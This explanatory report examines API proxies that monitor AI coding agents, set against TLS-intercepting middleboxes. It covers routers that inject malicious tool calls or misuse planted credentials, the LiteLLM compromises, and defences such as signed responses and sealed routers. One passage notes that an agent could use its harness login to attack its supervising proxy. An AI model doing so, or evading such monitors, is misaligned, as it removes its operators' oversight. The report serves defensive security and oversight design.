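Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the most dangerous capabilities may still need more computing power. Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest ones could have exceeded 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that new methods have since tripled efficiency. Training an equivalent model would then still take 10^26 operations, which requires a very large cluster. But efficiency gains like this would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. If efficiency tripled every year, a regulator would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years to keep catching equally capable models, and each cut would cover more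 developers.

Running costs fall as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of about five to ten a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. The paper attributes the fall partly to competition and better hardware, so the rate doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

One answer is to base limits on what a model can do instead of what went into it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient training lowers the loss just as more chips do, so efficiency gains don't weaken the limit. But the loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, and an outsider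 can't measure it by counting chips. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but considers loss alone insufficient.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median would be more than four times the 32,000 chips in the training example, though the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. Supporters of compute control reply that smuggled chips are expensive, come without the maker's support and are hard to gather into one large cluster. Location checks should raise the cost further for new chips. These obstacles make a large secret training run harder, but running Kimi K3 takes only 24 chips.

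## What network middleboxes teach about inspection and encryption

Long before companies ran AI agents, they inspected network traffic with middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that inspect or change traffic between two endpoints. An API proxy similarly sits between the harness and the model, and it has some of the same problems. It covers only part of the traffic, holds sensitive data as plain text, and can make the protocol harder to change. But a middlebox often has to impersonate the website at the other end, whereas a harness connects to an API proxy because the operator configured it to.

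### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered which jobs a network should do and which it should leave to the programs at either end. Their end-to-end argument is that the network cannot do a job completely and correctly by itself if the job needs knowledge that only those programs have, although a partial version may still be useful.

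"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file between two computers as its main example. Even if the network checks every packet, a faulty disk or a software bug can damage the file before or after it crosses the network. To catch such damage, the receiving program reads the saved file back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and returns it to the sender for comparison. Programmers at MIT once relied on a network that checked packets as they travelled between gateways, but not while they were in a gateway's memory. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied in memory. This corrupted some source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

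A partial check inside the network can still save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete on the first attempt about 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Resending lost packets along the way makes the transfer much faster, but the final checksum is still necessary.

The argument also allows controls that an endpoint might not want. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a network that encrypts everything leaving a computer, so that a misbehaving program cannot send out readable data. They treat this as a separate requirement from encryption between two communicating programs, and neither replaces the other. Firewalls and API proxies that block tool calls have a similar purpose. Moors later added in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that trust is an important criterion for deciding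 where to put a function.

For an API proxy, the end-to-end argument is mainly a warning about what the proxy's records can prove. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a delivery receipt shows only that a message arrived, while the sender usually wants to know whether the recipient acted on it. Similarly, a proxy's record that it forwarded a tool call does not show that the tool executed it.

### Firewalls and deep packet inspection

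A simple firewall allows or blocks traffic based on the addresses and port numbers in each packet. Deep packet inspection also reads the contents, for example to find malware in a download or a confidential document in an upload.

Encryption has made most of those contents unreadable. According to the Web Almanac, more than 98.8 per cent of requests from mobile devices in 2025 used HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic with TLS. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) examined 19 purposes for reading web traffic, from blocking malware to billing. It found that, without decrypting the traffic, ten of these are impossible and the other nine are possible only in a limited form. A company looking for leaks, for instance, can still see where data goes and how much is sent, but not what it contains.

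### How a middlebox decrypts TLS

To read the contents, a middlebox has to become an endpoint itself. This is called TLS interception, and it usually works as follows:

1. An administrator installs the middlebox's root certificate on the company's machines, which then trust any certificate that the middlebox signs.
2. A program on one of these machines tries to connect to a website, and the middlebox answers in the site's place.
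3. The middlebox creates a certificate with the site's name and signs it.
4. The program accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted session with the middlebox.
5. The middlebox sets up a separate encrypted session with the real site, and should check that site's certificate.
6. It decrypts the data arriving on each session, inspects it, and encrypts it again for the other.

```
program <== session 1 ==> middlebox <== session 2 ==> website
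                         (plain text)
```

The program never receives the website's own certificate, so it depends on the middlebox to check that the website is genuine. If the middlebox skips that check, the user's browser still shows a secure connection.

Certificate pinning can prevent interception. A program that uses it accepts only particular keys for a site, so it rejects the middlebox's certificate even though the machine trusts it. But Chrome, Firefox and Safari ignored pins when a certificate led back to a root that an administrator had installed, according to *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017). Some antivirus applications and internet-connected devices can be stricter, because they keep their own list of trusted roots, which an administrator may be unable to change.

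If the reporting feature in the failing-build example used pinning, it would refuse to connect through the middlebox. The customer record would stay inside the network, but the developers would lose their reports. If the administrator then exempted the reporting service from interception, the upload would go through unread.

Interception also removes only the TLS layer. If the endpoints have encrypted the message itself, the middlebox decrypts the session and finds more encrypted data, much as an API proxy does with a model's encrypted reasoning. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) says that a monitor can do little to stop two endpoints from communicating this way when an attacker controls both.

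### How common interception was, and how often it weakened security

Durumeric and colleagues measured interception from the web server's side. A browser names itself in each web request and has a characteristic way of opening a TLS connection. If the request names Firefox but the connection opens in a way Firefox never uses, other software has probably intercepted it. For example, 82 per cent of the connections they classed as intercepted offered a feature called Heartbeat, which none of the four main browsers had ever supported.

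The researchers applied this method to 7.75 billion connection attempts at three services. They compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's browser would have achieved alone. They called a connection "severely broken" if an attacker on the network could have decrypted it.

| Service | Period | Intercepted | Less secure, of those intercepted | Severely broken, of those intercepted |
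|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| E-commerce sites | August and September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

At Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, 10.9 per cent of the connections in the sample were intercepted. Interception weakened security for 45.3 per cent of those, or about 4.9 per cent of the sample. It improved security for 14 per cent of the intercepted connections, mostly because some users had outdated browsers.

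The Cloudflare rate is the least certain of the three. The first count was 31 per cent, but many of those connections probably came from automated programs that gave a false browser name, so Durumeric and colleagues limited the analysis to large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users.

These figures cover more than company middleboxes. Where Durumeric and colleagues could identify the product on the e-commerce sites, antivirus software accounted for 58 per cent of interceptions and corporate proxies for 35 per cent. Network middleboxes did much worse than average. Among e-commerce connections with signs of a middlebox, 62.3 per cent were less secure and 58.1 per cent were severely broken.

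Poor default settings were a large part of the problem. Durumeric and colleagues tested 12 corporate middleboxes, and 11 of them weakened connections in their default configuration. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) reports later tests of 13 products, carried out between July 2017 and March 2018, including 32 tests of how each product checked certificates. By default, four products did not check websites' certificates at all, and one of these still did not after the researchers turned the check on. Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, an outdated method that can let an attacker impersonate a site. Three came with a signing key that the manufacturer had generated in advance, so anyone who obtained the key from one copy of the product could impersonate websites to users of another copy.

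Newer measurements are less complete. Fisher and Valenta, in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, reported that software had intercepted 18.6 per cent of connections to Cloudflare in March 2019, excluding connections whose browser they could not identify. Including those connections, as the 2017 study did, gives a rate of 11.3 per cent, barely different from that study's. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*, found 42.75 million intercepted connections on one university network between September 2020 and August 2021. About 95 per cent of them involved certificates from security and network companies. The study was not designed to measure an overall rate, and its method misses some interceptions.

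*Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (October 2026) still cites the range of 4 to 10 per cent from Durumeric and colleagues. But their security results are out of date, because TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, dropped many of the weak options that those middleboxes offered. A middlebox can still fail to check a certificate.

An API proxy also opens a second connection, to the provider, and can make the same mistakes. Its job is easier because it connects to a few known providers instead of the entire web. Before sending real traffic through it, an operator can test whether it rejects certificates that are expired, have the wrong name or come from an unknown issuer.

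### Reading a message as the endpoint does

Even a monitor that can read everything may misinterpret it. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley and colleagues found that intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for attacks, can encounter traffic with more than one possible meaning. For example, a monitor may see two versions of the same fragment that contain different data. If it doesn't know which version the receiving computer will use, it could approve one message while the computer acts on another.

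Their defence is a traffic normaliser, a device that removes such ambiguities before the traffic reaches the monitor. In this example, it can drop one of the fragments so that the monitor and the computer receive the same data. Their test version could process 100,000 packets a second.

Normalising ambiguous traffic can disrupt legitimate uses of the network. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many network devices it can pass through, and if the counter is low, the monitor can't be sure the packet will reach its destination. The normaliser can raise the counter, but this breaks traceroute, a tool engineers use to find network faults. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site.

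API proxies have the same problem with tool calls. A proxy could normalise a call by parsing it and sending the harness a new copy written from the parsed version, so that the harness would receive exactly what the proxy had checked.

However, rewriting the call changes the model's turn, so a provider may reject later requests. A proxy can instead refuse any call that it cannot parse in exactly one way. This should cause little disruption, since a well-behaved model rarely produces such calls. With either method, the proxy still cannot tell what a command such as `make build` will do when it runs.

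### How inspection freezes a protocol

A middlebox that rejects unfamiliar fields can stop endpoints from adopting a new version of a protocol. Designers then avoid changes visible to middleboxes, and the protocol becomes hard to improve, which network engineers call ossification.

TLS 1.3's designers had to make its connections look like older ones so that some middleboxes wouldn't block them. The first message gives its highest version as 1.2 and lists the real versions in a separate extension. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot explain that this prevents middleboxes from rejecting the newer version. The message also includes a random session identifier, which makes it look like an attempt to resume an older connection. Other middleboxes accept the connection but downgrade it. According to Fisher and Valenta, users behind an older middlebox may get an old version of TLS even when both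 the browser and the website support the new one.

The same thing has begun to happen with API proxies, which is why Claude Code omits its tool timings by default when it runs behind one. A company that installs a proxy to learn more about its agents may therefore get less information from them at first.

A proxy that only records traffic can avoid this by forwarding every field it doesn't recognise. A proxy that blocks traffic has a harder choice, because a new field might give the agent a new ability, such as another tool on the provider's servers. It should probably forward unfamiliar headers and status events, but refuse unfamiliar types of tool until somebody has written a rule for them. The operator then has to keep the proxy up to date, or its developers will have to wait for every new tool.

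### Middleboxes with limited, visible access

Ordinary interception gives the middlebox access to everything, often without the user's knowledge. Naylor, Schomp and colleagues argued that companies use workarounds like this because TLS assumes that all processing takes place at the endpoints. Their alternative, *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (2015), divides a connection into parts called contexts, each with its own keys. One key lets a middlebox read a context, and another lets it make changes. A middlebox that blocks advertising trackers, for example, could read the addresses of web pages but not the pages themselves. Each endpoint supplies half of every key, so a middlebox gets access only if both agree.

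Two later designs address other weaknesses:

- **mbTLS**, from Naylor and colleagues (2017), works with endpoints that use ordinary TLS. It can give a middlebox the keys after the middlebox has proved which software it is running in a protected area of its processor.
- **maTLS** keeps a separate session for each stage of the journey. Every middlebox presents its own certificate, and the client can check the security of each stage and find out which middlebox changed a message.

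None of these designs has displaced ordinary interception. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot attribute this mainly to incentives. Ordinary interception needs no help from the website, but mcTLS needs support at both ends, and a website has little reason to do extra work so that a company can scan its employees' downloads. They examined 19 uses and found none in which both sides had a strong reason to cooperate. They also note that other researchers found security flaws in mcTLS, which had not gone through the formal analysis that TLS 1.3 received.

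Performance was a further obstacle for designs that hide the contents from the middlebox altogether. BlindBox lets a middlebox search encrypted traffic for keywords without decrypting it. With a typical set of 3,000 rules, it took 97 seconds to open a connection, and it increased the data sent by 500 per cent. A successor called PrivDPI prepares the rules much faster. Work on the other designs has also continued. *mdTLS* (2023), for example, aims to make middlebox-aware TLS more efficient.

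One related proposal, delegated credentials, did find early users. These credentials let a website authorise a company such as Cloudflare to act for it for a short time. Cloudflare and test versions of Firefox supported them by November 2019. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot think this happened because the credentials also limit the damage from theft, since a stolen one expires within days.

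Incentives are better aligned for API proxies than for network middleboxes, because the operator controls the harness and pays the provider. Providers such as Anthropic also publish instructions for connecting a proxy. Claude's API resembles mcTLS in some respects: a proxy can read tool calls but not the full reasoning, and the API can detect certain changes to the conversation. But Anthropic alone decides who can read Claude's reasoning, while mcTLS lets both endpoints decide what a middlebox may read.

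### How API proxies compare

| | Network middlebox that intercepts TLS | API proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Traffic that passes through it, from programs that accept its certificate | Model traffic from harnesses that connect to it |
| Plain text | Contents of every intercepted connection | Prompts, responses, and tool inputs and outputs |
| Unfamiliar fields | Rejecting them can block new versions of TLS | Rejecting them can block new features of the API |
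| Client's acceptance | Relies on an installed root certificate, often without the user's awareness | The harness is set to use the proxy's address |
| Content | Mostly protocols with a published grammar | Structured messages that contain free text and commands |
| Context | The middlebox must remember earlier packets | The harness often resends the conversation |

Coverage in both cases is partial and depends on the client. Firefox keeps its own list of trusted certificates, and Durumeric and colleagues found that some antivirus products intercepted other browsers but not Firefox. Claude Code's managed settings have the same limit, since they don't affect other harnesses.

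Middleboxes and API proxies both concentrate sensitive data in one place. Waked and colleagues point out that a flaw in a home user's antivirus software affects one or a few people, while a flaw in a company's middlebox can affect hundreds. An API proxy as large as PayPal's serves thousands, so an attacker who controlled it could read a great deal of source code and business data.

Several technical difficulties disappear when the client openly accepts the proxy. Waked and colleagues distinguish transparent proxies, which intercept traffic meant for another server, from explicit proxies, whose address is entered in the client's settings. An API proxy is normally explicit. It can use a certificate in its own name, so it does not have to impersonate the provider, and the harness can check that it has reached the right proxy. Pinning can even help, by restricting the harness to the company's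 proxy.

Natural language makes the API proxy's job harder. A network protocol has a specification that defines which messages are valid, so a normaliser can often remove an ambiguity by applying the rules. A tool call has a schema for its arguments, but no specification determines what "clean up the old customer files" means. One model might delete the files, and another might only rename them. If the proxy uses a different model as a judge, the judge may not interpret a sentence as the agent does. Using the same model would reduce the difference but not remove it, because the judge has different instructions and may have less of the conversation. A proxy should therefore be more reliable when judging the resulting tool call than when predicting the agent's behaviour from a sentence.

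An API proxy has an advantage over a network normaliser when the harness resends the whole conversation with each request. Handley and colleagues describe a "cold start" problem, in which a normaliser starts while connections are already in progress and lacks the earlier packets. A normaliser also has to store information about every open connection, and an attacker can try to exhaust its memory by opening more. An API proxy that has just restarted gets the conversation history back with the next request.

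The drawback is repeated work. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. A proxy that searches every request in full for customer data has to read about 20 million tokens, even though the final conversation contains only 200,000:

```
1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) = 1,000 × 20,100 = 20,100,000
```

The proxy can avoid most of this by storing a fingerprint of each message it has checked and searching only new or changed messages. It should search the whole conversation again when its rules change, and it still needs the full text for any rule that depends on several messages.

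## When the proxy itself is compromised or dishonest

An API proxy can supervise an agent only because it can read and change the agent's traffic. Anyone who controls the proxy can do the same. That might be an outsider who exploits a flaw in the software, or the proxy's owner, if a company sends its traffic through somebody else's proxy.

### What an attacker gains

An attacker who controls the proxy can read every conversation that passes through it, including source code, customer data and any passwords in files or command output. They can also copy the provider keys stored there. Keeping the keys only on the proxy protects them from careless developers, but makes the proxy a more valuable target.

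The ability to change messages matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. In the failing-build example, the model requests `python check_build.py`. A compromised proxy could send the harness a different command, which would run with the developer's permissions. An attacker who controls the proxy could also switch off its rules and falsify its log, so the operator might find nothing wrong there.

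### Why the harness can't detect a changed response

TLS confirms that the harness has reached the right proxy, but not that the proxy passed on what the model wrote. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a response into the text that a person reads and the fields that the harness acts on. The harness acts on these fields if their format is valid, without checking where they came from.

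The earlier argument about executions with the same record applies here, with the harness as the monitor. Suppose the model writes a command and the proxy forwards it, or the model writes something else and the proxy replaces it with that same command. If the harness receives identical messages in both cases, no check of those messages can tell the cases apart. A judging model could still flag the command as dangerous, but it couldn't determine whether the proxy had substituted it.

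A signature from the provider would let the harness tell a changed call from an original one, because the proxy doesn't have the provider's secret signing key and so can't sign a changed call. But Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforced such a check. Anthropic's test for edited conversations runs when the next request arrives, which is too late to stop the harness from carrying out the changed call.

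In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode against 400 prepared malicious changes. Without added protection, the agents stopped none of them.

### Routers sold and given away online

Many businesses and individuals offer access to other companies' models through their own API proxies, usually called routers or relays. Developers use them to save money, to reach several providers with one key, or to get models that a provider doesn't sell in their country.

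Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes their method. The researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back and recorded the effects. They also let the routers see monitored credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use.

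| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine routers that changed tool calls did so only under certain conditions. One forwarded the first 50 requests without tampering. The other changed tool calls only in sessions that ran without human approval, on projects in two programming languages. A short test would have missed both, so the true number may be higher than nine.

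About 2 per cent of the sampled routers changed tool calls. This figure can't be generalised to all API proxies because, according to Crosley, most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The paid sample is also too small to show whether paying helps. One of the 28 paid routers changed tool calls, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 per cent.

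An operator that runs its own proxy, by contrast, chooses the software, controls who has access, and has no motive to attack its own agents. The study doesn't measure how often outsiders break into such proxies. Its results are still relevant if the operator's proxy forwards requests to a router instead of directly to a provider. That router may buy access from another router, which the operator can't see. When Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak routers as decoys, they received other people's traffic, including 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which ran tool calls without requiring approval.

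Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers from another part of the market, mostly services with English sites that accept cards or PayPal. The routers offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to coding and set-up questions. But they sent separate, harmless requests, planted no credentials and executed nothing, so a router that tampers only during long autonomous sessions would probably have passed. The sample also wasn't random.

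They did find other discrepancies. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three routers reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions added to the request or an inflated count. One of the three let customers check their balance, and it had charged for the extra tokens. Answers from seven of the ten cheaper routers, and two of the other ten, also differed measurably from the official model's. One possible explanation is that these routers substituted a cheaper model, to which an operator's safety tests of the original might not apply.

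In a test by Wu and colleagues, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. The calls were to a harmless dummy tool, and the evidence doesn't show whether the router or something further along caused them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, none returned such calls. They recommend that the client enforce tool permissions itself, which would stop these calls whatever their cause.

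### Attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

Companies that run their own proxy still depend on its software. LiteLLM, one of the most widely used open-source API proxies, had several serious security problems in 2026.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index developers usually install Python packages from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appeared to search machines for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and send them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process, and that the attackers used stolen credentials to publish the packages. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks a build into fetching the wrong package. LiteLLM's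 account is probably more reliable because LiteLLM investigated its own systems.

Sources also disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the upload at 10:39. Dholakia and Jaff write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were gone from the index by 16:00. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, a window that covers both reported quarantine times.

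Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image specifies the exact version of each package it needs. But staying on an old version is also risky. In May, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The flaw, in the code that checks the proxy's own API keys, gave attackers access to the proxy's database. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attacks began within days of the flaw's disclosure.

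CISA listed another LiteLLM flaw on 8 June. According to The Hacker News (2026), it let any authenticated user run commands on the proxy's host and affected versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe in March, and 1.83.0, its first clean release after the attack. An operator therefore needs to pin its versions but still update quickly. A copy of CISA's record at CIRCL (2026), a Luxembourg computer security centre, gives a deadline of 22 June.

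Crosley describes a third flaw, fixed in August, that let any authenticated user make the proxy send its provider keys to an address of their choice. The proxy had checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check ignored settings nested inside other fields. Rules for tool calls can fail in the same two ways.

The June and August flaws are a particular problem for supervision because an attacker needed only an ordinary login to exploit them. A harness needs a login to use the proxy, and a coding agent can often read the files where the harness keeps it. The agent could, in principle, use that login to attack the proxy that supervises it. Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that nobody can tamper with it, and a proxy with either flaw doesn't meet it.

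### Checks and logs outside the proxy

The available remedies protect different things:

| Remedy | Changed tool calls | Reading of conversations | Theft of provider keys | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the agent's machine | Stops some | No protection | No protection | Operator |
| Append-only log | Helps an investigation | No protection | No protection | Operator |
| Signed responses | Detects them | No protection without further encryption | No protection | Provider and operator |
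| Router sealed in hardware | Prevents them | Hides the text, but not its size or timing | No protection in the current design | Whoever runs the router, and its clients |

An operator can add the first two without anyone else's help. Liu and colleagues tested a check that allows only downloads from approved domains and installs of approved packages. According to Crosley, it blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless ones, but it failed every time against attacks designed to get around it. A second method, which scored calls for suspicious features, flagged 89 per cent of the plain attacks but only about half of the evasive ones, with 6.7 per cent false alarms. Fu and colleagues likewise found that approved lists and a reviewing model helped Claude Code only partly.

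Such a check also has to fail closed, which may take extra work. Claude Code can run a hook before each tool call, but if the hook crashes or times out, the call continues through the normal permission process, and a session that approves everything automatically will run it. Crosley advises writing the hook so that it refuses anything it can't parse, and confirming that it runs on the first call.

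An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. In Liu and colleagues' design, each entry contains the request, the response, the router's address and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the response. Entries took about 1.26 KB each, though long coding sessions would need much more if the log kept them in full. The log helps the operator find out which sessions and credentials an attacker could have reached, but it can't prevent an attack.

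The harness, or another program outside the proxy, should write this log, since an attacker who controls the proxy could falsify any log the proxy writes. Even then, the log shows what the harness received, which may not be what the model wrote. To detect a change, the operator would need to compare the log with the provider's copy, which may not exist under zero data retention.

### Signed responses

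Luo and colleagues' system, sign-c, adds a signature to the parts of a response that the harness acts on:

1. The provider puts the tool call into a standard form and signs it.
2. The proxy reads and forwards the response, and may reformat it.
3. A small program beside the harness puts the received call into the same standard form and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is wrong or missing, the program rejects the response.

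The standard form is necessary because honest proxies often change the spacing or the order of fields, so a signature over the whole response exactly as sent would fail for much of their traffic. With sign-c, the signature stays valid if a proxy adds spaces around `"make build"`, but not if it changes the command to `"make install"`.

In tests on new-api, a popular open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167 per cent to response times, or about 1.7 milliseconds on a 10-second response. This delay is too small to be an obstacle, but providers have to adopt sign-c for it to work. Signatures don't stop the proxy from copying secrets out of requests, but sign-c can optionally encrypt the messages to prevent this.

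Signatures make legitimate supervision harder. If an operator's proxy replaces a dangerous command with a harmless one, the harness will reject the replacement as a forgery. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts to solve this problem. The provider signs its original response, and the proxy signs a statement that it turned that response into another. The harness accepts the result only if it trusts the proxy that signed the receipt.

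AEX also covers streamed responses, by including each fragment in a chain of hashes:

```
chain[0] = hash(request)
chain[i] = hash(chain[i-1], hash(i, fragment[i]))
```

Each value depends on the request and on every fragment so far, so removing or reordering a fragment changes the result. The provider can sign values as it streams the response, so the harness can verify a tool call before the response ends. If a proxy has edited the stream, those early signatures no longer apply, and the harness must wait for the complete response.

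The receipts show who made a change, but not whether it was reasonable. An attacker who controls a trusted proxy, including its signing key, could sign a malicious change. An operator could limit this risk by letting the proxy withhold tool calls but never rewrite them. A compromised proxy could then stop work or let a dangerous call through, but it couldn't invent a command.

### Routers sealed in hardware

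*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a router that needs no help from the provider. It handles plain text only inside an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates even from the administrator of the machine. (The system is called AEGIS, but has no connection with Yuan and colleagues' Aegis.) It works as follows:

1. Whoever runs the router publishes the enclave's source code and records a fingerprint of the finished program in a public append-only log.
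2. The client reviews the code, rebuilds the program and checks that the fingerprint matches.
3. When a session starts, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program in the enclave.
4. A small program beside the harness checks the statement before it sends any of the conversation.
5. The enclave forwards messages unchanged, and only to providers on a fixed list.

The machine outside the enclave can't read or alter a tool call, but it receives token counts, response times and similar usage data, so it can still bill customers and choose between accounts.

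| Measurement | Median added delay |
|---|---|
| Small request, same router without the enclave | 3.7 ms |
| Small request, sealed router | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB request, sealed router | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request, sealed router | 183 ms |

Sealing adds about 2 milliseconds to a small request, plus 12 milliseconds to open each session. Agents that resend the whole conversation produce larger requests as they work. But even if all 200 requests in a task were 1 MB, the router would add only about 10 seconds to the task.

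The client still has to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken the hardware in other enclave systems. It also has to trust its own review of the code. The trusted part is 851 lines long, to make that review practical. In a small trial with ten planted faults, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. An observer on the host can also get some information from the size and timing of messages, and can sometimes reconstruct text from them.

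The provider keys are a more serious gap for most operators, because they remain on the host. If an attacker had used LiteLLM's June flaw to run commands there, sealing would have protected the conversations but not the keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* suggests encrypting the keys so that only the enclave can read them, but its prototype doesn't do this.

### Whether sealing blinds the operator's own monitor

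A monitor that runs on the host of a sealed router would receive only usage data. If the test suite in the failing-build example printed the customer record to the screen, the monitor couldn't detect the record in the next request or stop it from reaching the provider. The router's enclave doesn't contain a content monitor either. The design protects clients from whoever runs the router, but a company supervising its own agents needs to read their traffic.

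The simplest solution is to inspect the traffic before it is sealed. The harness could connect to the company's proxy, which would check each request and then pass it to a sealed router run by somebody else. The company would keep its monitor, and the router's operator would learn little. But the text would still be readable at the company's proxy, so this wouldn't help if that proxy were compromised.

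The company could also protect that proxy by putting the monitor inside the enclave, but the trusted program would then be larger and harder to review. By a broader count, the sealed router has 1,236 lines, while a comparable open-source gateway that processes messages inside its enclave has 10,434. If the monitor's rules were part of the program, every update to them would also change the program's fingerprint, and clients would have to review the new version or accept it because it carries a signature they already trust.

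The monitor would also have to report its findings without exposing the conversation. In OpenAI's design for customers with zero data retention, alerts contain only a category and a severity. An enclave could send the same kind of alert and save an encrypted copy of the full text for the company's investigators, with the key stored on another machine.
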